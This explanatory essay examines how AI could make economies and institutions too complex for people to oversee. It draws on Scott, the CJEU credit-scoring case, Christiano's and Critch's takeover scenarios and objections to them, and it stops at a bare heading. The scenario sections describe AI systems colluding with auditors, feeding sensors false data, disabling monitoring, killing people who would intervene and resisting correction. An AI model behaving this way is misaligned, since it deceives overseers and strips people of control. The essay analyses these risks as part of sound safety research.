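# How advanced AI could make society and the economy too complex for people to monitor

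## What it means for a society to be legible

Societal legibility is how well the members of a society, and its public bodies, can see and understand what goes on in its economy and institutions. The idea has become important to the study of artificial intelligence because firms and governments are giving AI systems more of their ordinary work, such as scoring applicants, setting prices, ordering supplies and sorting claims. Some researchers fear that people will lose track of this activity and then lose the means to correct it when it goes wrong.

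A case from Austria shows how the problem can affect one person. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The operator simply pointed to the agency's check, according to *ECJ*, a heise online news report. Her credit score was in fact good, if *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, is correct.

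To judge that refusal, CK would need to know which facts about her went into the assessment, whether they were correct, and what would have changed the outcome. The operator, which bought the assessment, would need to know how often people with that rating fail to pay a small phone bill, and how many reliable customers it is turning away. A regulator would need to know how many people are refused because of the score, who they are, and how many other companies use it. It could settle CK's complaint and still learn very little about any of this.

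### Seeing like a state

Most writers on the legibility of societies take their sense of the word from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the American political scientist James C. Scott. In his account, the state is what reads society. Premodern states knew little about their subjects' land, harvests or wealth, and often could not tell one subject from another, so they taxed and conscripted clumsily. Over several centuries, officials remedied this by introducing permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, land registers and official languages. Each reform replaced a local practice that outsiders could not follow with a standard form that a clerk in the capital could record and compare.

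Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) uses road names as an example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names don't confuse locals, but they would confuse an ambulance dispatcher. On state maps, the road is Route 77. Which naming system is clearer depends on who needs to find the road.

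Scott worried about everything the grid leaves out, and he uses forestry as an example. Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony learned to estimate the timber in a whole forest from a sample plot. Assistants walked through the plot with nails colour-coded by tree size, put the matching nail in each tree, and worked out the count from the nails they had left. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. The crown could predict its revenue from the resulting tables, but they left out the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark, insects and birds, along with the peasants who lived off much of this.

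Until then, the detail was missing only from the records. Then the foresters planted new forests to match the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. The first crop grew very well, and because a crop could take eighty years to mature, nobody had much reason to doubt the method for decades. The second generation grew less well, because the planted trees had been depleting the soil that the old forest had built up. A forestry writer whom Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

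Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, and he argues that every formal scheme depends on it. As evidence, he cites work-to-rule strikes, in which employees can nearly halt production by following the rulebook exactly and doing nothing else.

Scott does not oppose legibility itself, which states can use to help people or to harm them. Public health officials in the United States used a network of sample hospitals to discover Legionnaires' disease. In 1941, under Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents, and the map guided the round-up. Scott thinks simplification leads to full-scale disaster only when it is combined with an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist.

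Scott adds that companies simplify too, but that for them simplification must be profitable. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) applies the idea to the categories Facebook used to sort its users for advertisers. Facebook had plenty of data but still a rather poor picture of its users. In a 2019 survey Rinehart cites, 27 percent of users felt that the categories misrepresented them, and Facebook had put another 11 percent in no category.

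### Turning the question round

In all of these examples, someone at the centre observes everyone else. AI can help them see more, and the surveillance of citizens is a serious subject of its own. The fear about an automated society is the reverse, that people may be unable to understand the economy and the state they live under.

Scott also discusses this, though it is not his main concern. New systems of land tenure were clear to tax officials, but villagers now had to deal with title deeds, fees and land clerks. "What was simplifying to an official was mystifying to most cultivators," he writes. In the Mekong Delta, some Vietnamese intermediaries who had mastered the French paperwork became landlords of entire villages. *In a State's Eye*, a review of Scott's book in the magazine Reason, draws a general lesson from the enclosure of common land, which is that the new system was as complex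 as the old one but put the burden of that complexity on different people.

A single reform can make a society more legible to its rulers and less legible to its members. A claim that AI will make the economy more transparent, through better dashboards and live data, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom. In *Legibility, answerability, and refusal*, Lubin and Beny (2026) ask on the citizen's behalf, "can I read what reads me?" They also want people judged by automated systems to have a way to answer back and a way to decline without losing access to ordinary life, and they insist that none of the three is worth much without the others.

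This problem predates AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that the American state had already grown too complex for its overseers to judge decisions on their substance. They lacked the time and expertise, so they began policing procedure instead.

### Four conditions

People use "legible" for anything from published source code to a citizen's sense of knowing where she stands. The following four conditions are a working distinction and not a standard list from the literature. For people to hold an activity to account:

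1. someone must have recorded it;
2. those who need to judge it must have access to the records;
3. they must be able to understand them;
4. someone must be able to act on what they find.

The first three make an activity legible, and the fourth makes it accountable, meaning that affected people or their representatives can demand reasons for it and have it corrected.

Records come first because everything else depends on them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in AI governance, starts from the observation that an agency held accountable through documents can account only for what it has recorded. The best kind of record is an audit trail, which lets an outsider reconstruct who did what and when. In CK's case, some record evidently existed, since a company had processed her data and produced a rating.

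*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), recounts an Austrian court's final decision that Dun & Bradstreet broke EU data protection law. The company had given the woman whose credit it assessed neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor a sufficient explanation of why it couldn't. Companies in such disputes usually cite trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that they must give the allegedly secret material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

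On the third condition, the Court said that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. Merely communicating an algorithm does not count as an explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the same point about government in general, arguing that people need to be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate the way an authority governs them, and that disclosure without structure can leave them more confused.

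That leaves the power to act. EU data protection law, in a passage quoted in an earlier credit-scoring case (CJEU, 2023), calls for human intervention, an explanation and a right to challenge the decision. CK had an authority and courts to turn to, but the process was slow. A Vienna court decided to refer its questions to the CJEU in February 2022, and the answer came in February 2025 (CJEU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). The dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and after those three years the case still had to go back to Vienna.

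Even a complete victory for CK would change little for the operator or the regulator. The operator could still be buying decisions it had no way to assess. The regulator would have a detailed record of one refusal, but it couldn't see what was happening across the market unless somebody collected records of the others.

### Complexity, secrecy and opaque models

Discussions of AI and transparency tend to run three different obstacles together. They call for different remedies, so the confusion does real harm.

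Complexity means that a system has too many parts, affecting one another in too many ways, for an observer to follow, even if nobody is hiding anything. It depends partly on the observer. Scott describes Russian villages whose narrow, interleaved strips of farmland bewildered surveyors but were simple enough to the people who ploughed them. Secrecy means that somebody has the information and withholds it. A court order can force them to disclose it, but the disclosed records may still be too complex to follow. Model opacity means that no one, including the developers, can say why a particular AI model produced a particular output.

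*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) separates what is legible inside an AI model from what is legible within the states, companies and platforms that use it, and it is possible to have one without the other. Suppose two online shops sell the same item. The first sets its price 2 percent above the second's, perhaps because it has better reviews, and the second sets its price 1 percent below the first's. Both rules are short and simple. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 1.02 × 0.99, or 1.0098, so it rises by about 1 percent a round and doubles after roughly 71 rounds, or about three days if the shops update hourly. Neither rule contains an instruction to double the price, and a customer who read only one of them could not tell why it had doubled.

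With two shops, an analyst who has both rules can find the answer in minutes. With thousands of firms, each revising its rules in response to the rest, the explanation depends on the order of moves across all of them, and it's possible that no one has a record of that order. People could understand every model in such an economy and still be unable to understand the economy as a whole. Communication between AI systems may make the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "legibility collapse" and discusses an argument by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that the compressed signals and improvised shorthand that would make coordination between such systems efficient would also make it harder for people to read. This is a prediction about what is likely to emerge, and the paper treats the remedy as an open question.

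Conversely, a decision can be accountable even if nobody can explain the model behind it. A bank might use such a model to assess loan applications and log every application and output. An outside auditor could rerun the model with a different income or postcode to see what changes. Refused applicants could reach an employee with the authority to overturn the result, and the regulator would compare refusals with later defaults. The Court of Justice took a similar approach when it suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which requires access to the model's inputs and outputs but not an understanding of its internal workings.

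*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats ordinary opacity as an engineering problem that better tools may solve. The more serious problem it identifies is reasoning that overseers could not evaluate even if they could see it. A diligent reader can in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. An auditor can test a bank's lending model without an explanation of its decisions because anyone can tell whether a borrower repaid. But outside testing doesn't work when only the machine can tell whether the result was good.

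### Four terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human instruction. An agent told to find a cheaper supplier of cardboard boxes might search for offers, write to the sellers, negotiate a price and place the order.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they actually want. In the 1790s, France's government, the Directory, wanted to tax houses by size. Measuring houses is tedious, so its assessors counted doors and windows instead.

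*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. When France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, peasants built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but Scott reports that the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century. The tax remained in force until 1917.

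*Verification* is checking that work did what was intended, including in ways nobody specified. For example, when a company orders boxes, they may arrive at the right size and a lower price but fall apart in the rain, which the instructions didn't mention. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that a person could check in seconds. People can't check longer and more important tasks that quickly.

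### The claim in two strengths

The weak form of the claim is that oversight gets harder as AI takes over more economic and administrative work. Records multiply, fewer people can interpret them, and checking becomes the slow and expensive part of any task. Catalini and his co-authors base their economic analysis on this claim and call people's capacity to verify the binding constraint on growth.

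The strong form of the claim is that people permanently lose the ability to correct the system. The fictional futures written by Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, two AI safety researchers, lean this way. Other work suggests how a society that is hard to monitor might become one that people can no longer correct. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing workers with AI depletes the human skills that keep complex systems governable. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes the risk that institutions will delegate judgment to systems they cannot fully examine, and that society will no longer have people who can tell a sound result from one that only looks sound.

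It is fairly easy to imagine evidence for the weak form, such as delays, costs and undetected errors. The strong form requires much more, because "permanently" rules out every case in which people noticed late, suffered serious harm and then fixed the problem. CK's three-year wait is evidence for the weak form but, if anything, against the strong one, because a court could still make the company answer.

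## Scenarios of an automated economy that people cannot follow

The strong form of the claim requires a world where no court could have helped CK, however long she waited. Nobody can study such a world, so researchers who worry about it have written stories about how it might arise. Christiano published two, in 2019 and 2021, and Critch published several versions of another in 2021.

A story can show how each event could lead to the next without anyone behaving absurdly, and where someone could have stopped the sequence, but not how likely the sequence is. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen. Christiano concedes in *What failure looks like* (2019) that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. In the comments under that post, Christiano (2019) added that his median expectation was that people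 would solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

That problem is alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what the people using them want. In all of these stories, some systems pursue the wrong goal, companies or countries compete, and people lose track of what is going on. Only the last of these is a failure of legibility, and its share of the damage varies a good deal between the stories.

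### Repairs that need repairing

The 2019 story starts by comparing winning votes with informing voters. Because votes are easy to count, campaigners who want Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, without understanding much. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because the helper has no quick way to measure success. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, searches through enormous numbers of possible strategies for those that score well. Christiano therefore expects it to help much more with winning votes than with informing voters.

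Institutions already favour what they can measure, and in this scenario they give their AI systems proxies to pursue. Companies aim for profit as a proxy for value to customers, while police forces aim for fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security. Over time, pursuing these proxies stops achieving what people wanted. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police keep complaints down by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors who try to do good with their money are surrounded by advisers who falsely convince them that they have succeeded.

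This is Goodhart's law with a much more capable optimiser, and it is also harder to detect. Anyone walking past could see when French peasants had built houses with fewer windows, but a police force that hides its failures also removes the evidence that the proxy has gone wrong. The bad goals therefore cause some of the illegibility in the story.

For a while, people cope by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. If a city finds that its police are discouraging complaints, for example, it can survey residents instead. If the police then learn to influence the survey, the city needs another measure. As the system grows more complex, people can no longer reason out which repair will help, so they choose repairs by trial and error too, and they need another proxy to judge whether each repair has worked.

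Up to this point in the scenario, wrong goals cause harm and people correct it, much as they do with badly chosen targets today. From here on, the loss of understanding does damage because the corrections are also aimed at the wrong goals.

Competition makes it hard to back out, because a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The slowdown also looks like a failure, because apparent prosperity is one of the things the automated system optimises. People do get richer for a time, so informed observers can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that something is.

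The second part of the post describes a scenario in which AI systems seek influence for its own sake, ending in a sudden breakdown. This scenario depends much more than the first on what the systems are trying to achieve, and less on what people can measure.

The slow decline might not last long. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the comments that it would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people without it would soon lose control almost completely. If he is right, a long period in which society gradually becomes harder to understand is the least likely part of the scenario. Christiano agreed that the period might seem quite brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or so, but thought it was the last time anyone could have changed the outcome.

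### Judging plans by their results

Christiano's second story, from April 2021, describes in much more detail how people stop understanding the economy. It begins with AI running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated funds invest in companies based on automated audits. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms being built, and events still make sense to them.

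Then the plans become too difficult for people to follow. Engineers can't say why one robot design is better than another, or how much reliability a factory has given up to save money. Investors can't assess a proposal that depends on strange forecasts of the economy six months ahead. They stop asking whether a plan is sensible and judge it by its results. The company pays its shareholders, customers like the products, and the cities survive in the war games.

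At first, people can spot the failures. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it because corrupted messages from the city falsely indicate that all is well.

People can fix each of these problems. They penalise the adviser once they discover the fraud, score the factory on the corrected accounts, and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn to produce results that look good today and that next year's investigators will not find suspicious. People add more sensors and cameras, as well as auditors to check the existing auditors.

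Each addition is reasonable, but together they form a monitoring system that machines increasingly build and run. The world it monitors also becomes stranger. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, and chief executives sound well informed because their AI assistants write their talking points. After a series of drone attacks, governments adopt rules for tracing each attack to someone who is held responsible. The rules keep cities safe, but nobody understands how.

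By the end, people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI. If they take the factory apart, they find machinery whose purpose they can't work out. Some automated auditors tell them there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always say there is one but can never demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. Unable to tell real warnings from false ones, people grow numb to both. Eventually the machines disable the sensors or feed them false data, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene. No report mentions any of this.

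Illegibility matters more in this scenario than in the 2019 story. The AI systems have the wrong goal, which is that nobody should ever report trouble, but that goal does limited harm as long as people can check for themselves whether reports are true. This society meets the first two of the four conditions, because it records almost everything and people can consult the records. It fails the third, because people can't understand the records. For some time people could still shut the system down, but competition keeps them from doing so, since a country that shut it down alone would become militarily irrelevant.

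The story also shows why adding sensors doesn't solve the problem. People can use the sensors they have to design better ones, but they can only optimise for what they already measure. To go further, someone has to foresee a new way of being fooled, and people are slow at this. The best time to intervene is therefore early, while people can still tell real warnings from bogus ones.

In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales. None of these figures is the probability of the story, and multiplying them wouldn't give it either, because the outcome depends on how hard alignment is and how well society copes. He suspected that a real society would be less unified and might fall into fraud, theft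 and mutual blame much earlier. He also thought the story would be significantly less scary if change came slowly, since people would have more time to solve the problems.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) pointed out that most people already live among things they can't explain. If someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he would know only that it somehow delivers things, and he would trust that somebody had arranged it for a sensible reason. In the future he describes, perhaps no human will know the reason, but he says that even this is not inherently bad.

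Christiano worries that the less people understand an AI system's decisions, the more they will train it on the outcomes and rely on other AI systems to catch bad behaviour. A system penalised for corrupting records may learn to leave them alone, or to corrupt them only where nobody will find out, and he said it was unclear which it would learn. AI systems also monitor one another in his hopeful futures. On this account, people lose a safeguard when they can no longer follow what AI systems do, and whether disaster follows depends on whether those systems are aligned. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, are less confident that a society would keep serving people it no longer needed.

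### Companies that trade with one another

Alignment plays a smaller part in Critch's story. A well-known precursor to it is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and profits each time. An automated fund buys the company, which eventually makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy is growing quickly, but nobody benefits.

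Alexander then argues against his own story. Every chain of customers should end with a person, because the first companies had to sell to people and the next ones sold to companies that sold to people. Every chain of owners should also end with a person. But he suggests this might fail by accident, for example if a steel company and a mining-robot company each accepted the other's product as payment and kept expanding forever. He also points to a real price spiral, in which two programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

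The economy's original purpose could also be lost gradually along a long chain of companies. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each departs slightly from what the one before it wanted, the last could end up far from the original purpose. For instance, if every link preserved 99 percent of that purpose, only about 37 percent would remain after a hundred links. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the drift, but in a working market customers correct much of it by refusing to pay. Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would transform the world before an economy had time to form around it.

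*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's 2021 essay, credits Alexander and describes how such an economy could arise, which Alexander's sketch does not. In version 1a, technology companies sell software to help managers run their firms, and the software proves able to do almost all of the managing. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster and more inventively, so they increasingly trade materials, property, construction and utilities with one another. Together they form the production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. The web's remaining human workers retire on generous terms.

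These companies soon find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators want to know how they produce so much so cheaply, but without payments in human currencies there is no paper trail, and regulators learn little from audits. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can't help, because competition cases depend on harm to consumers, who are getting very cheap goods.

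Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended for anyone to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The currency is the least plausible part of this scenario. A digital payment system can keep better records than cash does, so the scenario works only if the companies keep those records where auditors can't reach them or in a form auditors can't follow. A government that anticipated this could require records that auditors can access and understand.

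In version 1c, governments do roughly that. Some banks automate and keep up with the flow of payments, and regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what companies spend, why, and how society benefits. Then some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must loosen their rules or lose importance. Some citizens call for a shutdown, but governments see no way to impose one without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so the scenario ends the same way as before.

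Illegibility plays a limited role in both versions. In 1a, the records are missing, which is the first of the four conditions. In 1c, the records exist and regulators can demand them, but nobody can act on them, which is the fourth. People in both versions fully understand their situation by the end, but this doesn't save them. Illegibility matters because it delays that understanding until people depend on the companies. Competition causes this dependence, and in 1c it also makes regulation fail.

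Critch wrote several versions of the scenario to show how little the details matter. In version 1b, AI replaces engineers before managers. In version 1d, automated organisations that trade in a new currency take over the economy within a couple of years. The versions share what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up, so the process doesn't depend on any particular agent. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that friend alone.

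In the economic scenario, competitive pressure keeps everyone from stopping. Critch concludes that making one company's AI safe, or shutting one company down, may achieve little, because a rival will take its place. He wants AI systems that strongly prefer to keep humans in charge, as well as arrangements that reduce the pressure to compete. Between countries, these arrangements would presumably be agreements.

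The analogy makes the outcome look more certain than it is. The walkers have already agreed where to eat, but companies and countries head for full automation only if the cautious ones lose out to competitors. Critch himself cites work showing that competition over standards has sometimes raised standards or moved them towards the middle.

### Whether people would notice in time

The simplest objection to the 2019 story is that people usually notice when an optimiser gives them the wrong thing. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the options, and the computer then prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several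 more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet.

An early critic of Christiano used this episode to argue that people try a powerful new method on everything, quickly find out where it fails, and stop using it there. Computers did not make people forget about love or justice, although neither can be measured in a spreadsheet. The critic also saw no sign of Christiano's story in the AI of the 2010s. Similarly, Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, argued that since the Industrial Revolution, societies have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept improving.

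Christiano's defenders replied that the story is about an economy that AI mostly runs (one of them guessed more than 90 percent), and that such an economy has no historical precedent. They also pointed out that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, so its bad advice did him no harm. An AI system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone reviews its plan.

The vinegar example has another weakness. Dantzig could see that the diet was ridiculous because he knew, without the computer, what people eat. The objection is strong wherever people can still judge results independently, but Christiano's 2021 story is about people losing that ability.

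A less comfortable precedent is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke 2020) reports that in one year New York's recorded crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40 percent. The recorded figures no longer matched reality, as Christiano would expect, and people found out because they could ask the officers.

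Clarke worried that AI systems would be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people can inspect an AI system far more closely than a human brain. He argued that an institution should stay about as easy to understand as before if AI systems replace its workers one at a time, but would probably become harder to understand if a single system replaced the whole institution. Another commenter thought the difficulty would start sooner, because it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

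Clarke added that companies might not replace workers one for one. Human organisations are built around people who start at the bottom and learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. Shah granted that his case for readable institutions was not particularly strong. Whether it holds will depend on design choices that companies have yet to make, including whether to keep distinct roles that an outsider can question separately.

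Noticing might not be enough in any case. Clarke lists five reasons why a society might fail to reverse course:

- each actor gains in the short term by continuing;
- influential people profit from the situation and resist regulation;
- it is honestly unclear whether things are going badly;
- people have come to depend on the technology and have lost the skills to replace it;
- the AI systems themselves resist being changed.

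Only the third reason is directly about legibility, although lost skills also make a system harder to understand. One of Clarke's precedents, the colonisation of New Zealand, shows how much control people can lose for the other reasons. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. A tribe without guns risked devastation by its neighbours, so each had reason to trade, and collectively they lost control of the country. Some sales rested on promises about land use that the British buyers broke, and clearer dealings would have helped in those cases. But a chief with armed neighbours would have needed guns even with perfect information.

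### What economists know about delegation

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Christiano has overlooked a large body of research. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, his reply to the 2019 story, Hanson treats AI systems as what economists call agents, who are paid to act for someone else, called the principal. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often earn more than the job requires, and economists call the excess an agency rent.

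Hanson expects the losses from imperfect delegation to grow roughly in line with the amount of work done. If AI lets people do twice as much, they may lose twice as much and still come out well ahead. He reads Christiano as predicting that the losses will outgrow the gains until people are catastrophically worse off, and he knows of nothing in the literature that supports this. In most models of delegation, the agents already reason perfectly, and the losses are typically modest.

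Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to manage the kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse with smarter ministers, and suspects the child does better. He says anyone who thinks AI is different should have to argue for it.

When two researchers who had studied this literature put Hanson's objection to Christiano, he said that his story does not need unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents and accumulate them. People might become richer than before while their share of influence over the future shrank. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. This answers Hanson's objection, but it makes the 2019 story milder than its language about manipulation and extortion suggests.

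The same researchers found that economists had mostly studied other situations. Economists usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and that courts can enforce the contract. The researchers found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They concluded that the literature offers little evidence for or against catastrophe, because most of its models exclude catastrophe by assumption.

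Hanson's summary of the research also supports the argument about legibility more than he suggests. He writes that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when information about outcomes is noisier, and when agents can coordinate more easily. He does not list intelligence. All three of his conditions appear in the 2021 story, where people can't follow the factories, the reports are unreliable, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In Hanson's example of a child monarch, rival ministers protect the child because they can expose one another in terms the child understands. If only other ministers could understand the accusations, the child would be in the same position as Christiano's inspectors. The economics of delegation therefore gives some support to the weak form of the claim, that oversight gets harder as work becomes harder to see, but does not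 settle the strong form.

### Why a loyal company would turn on its owners

Christiano also questioned the production web, asking Critch why an automated company that was aligned with its shareholders would ever act against them. Such a company might automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as possible, but it would still give the proceeds to its owners. If the economy was heading for disaster, a loyal AI chief executive could explain this to the board. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity. Christiano suspected that the companies in the story were simply misaligned, and that Critch had not explained how they became so.

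Critch answered with a more detailed account of one boardroom. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down while its rivals are gaining, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without consulting it. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts that. Every other board is doing the same, and each wishes the rest would stop. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining between companies. He also objects to treating alignment as something a company either has or lacks, because a system can be very nearly aligned and small gaps can still add up over a million decisions.

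In this reply, the company becomes illegible when the board, which could still understand it, chooses not to because understanding takes time. Competition causes the illegibility, which then lets the company drift further from what its owners want. The reply also implies that a rule requiring every company to keep the meetings would give the boards what they all privately want, provided no country let its companies opt out.

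Christiano accepted that competition pushes companies to produce and invest, but he thought that continuing to look after human interests would reduce efficiency too little to decide who wins. Critch agreed about the long run but not about the early years, when he expects companies that care only about growth to pull ahead before anyone can strike a bargain. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a company loses by staying understandable to its board, which a more detailed story would not settle. If the loss is very small, boards can keep the meetings and the production web never gets started.

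## Whether a society must be understood in order to serve people

A board may understand its own company, but no board or government has ever understood the whole economy. Shops still have bread every morning, which is a serious objection to the idea that people must understand a system for it to serve them. If an economy of human workers can run well without anyone understanding all of it, perhaps an economy of machines can too.

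### Tin and pencils

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning, makes the classic case that an economy can serve people without anyone understanding all of it. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about a particular time and place, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. Planners can't gather it as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. He concluded that decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot". All that person needs to learn about the rest of the world is how scarce the things he uses have become, and he can learn that from prices.

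When a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal, its price rises. Buyers cut back, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so the people who already used them cut back too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although only a handful know what happened. Hayek saw it as an achievement that so few need to know. He quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who thought that civilisation advances as people become able to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them.

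In *I, Pencil*, the American free-market campaigner Leonard Read (1958) went further and claimed that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The cedar comes from Oregon and northern California, the graphite from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Read also counts the people who grow the loggers' coffee and the lighthouse keepers who guide the ships. Nobody directs all these people, and the president of the pencil company knows only a tiny part of what they know.

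The pencil economy as a whole fails the third of the four conditions because no one can understand it, but this does no obvious harm. So a sensible demand for legibility can't require anyone to understand everything.

But Hayek assumes that somebody understands each part of the economy. His "man on the spot" knows his own surroundings, cares how things turn out and is free to act. In a fully automated economy, a machine would take his place, and perhaps nobody would understand any part of it.

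In his introduction to Read and Friedman's edition of *I, Pencil*, Milton Friedman explains that anyone who buys a pencil is exchanging a little of their own services for those of the thousands of people who helped to make it. He is also assuming that somebody wants the buyer's services, because the buyer can't make the exchange otherwise.

### Why the economy has served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when nobody wants people's labour. They accept that the economy mostly gives people what they want, using coffee as an example. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas have built a system to supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The system responds to customers because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. In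 the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of national output, and around 60 percent of output has gone to workers for more than a century.

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
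3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

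Kulveit and colleagues call people's influence on society explicit when they exert it deliberately and implicit when it comes from society's dependence on them. They think people underrate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. One that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly, and the soldiers can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

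The two kinds overlap, because some explicit methods also depend on people's economic usefulness. Workers go on strike deliberately, but a strike works only if the employer needs them, and a boycott works only if the company needs those customers' money. Of the explicit methods, voting depends least on economic usefulness, although it still requires officials who respect the result.

The fifth step is that redistributing income may not solve the problem. If people lose their wages to AI, a government could tax the automated companies and pay everyone an income, so people could go on buying coffee. But citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. This would move the problem from the economy to the state and give the state more power over its citizens.

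Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and rely little on taxing their people, are the nearest thing to historical evidence here. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these states can become more independent of their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This fits the argument but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so even the worst of them doesn't show what happens when a government needs nobody.

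### A sack of coffee

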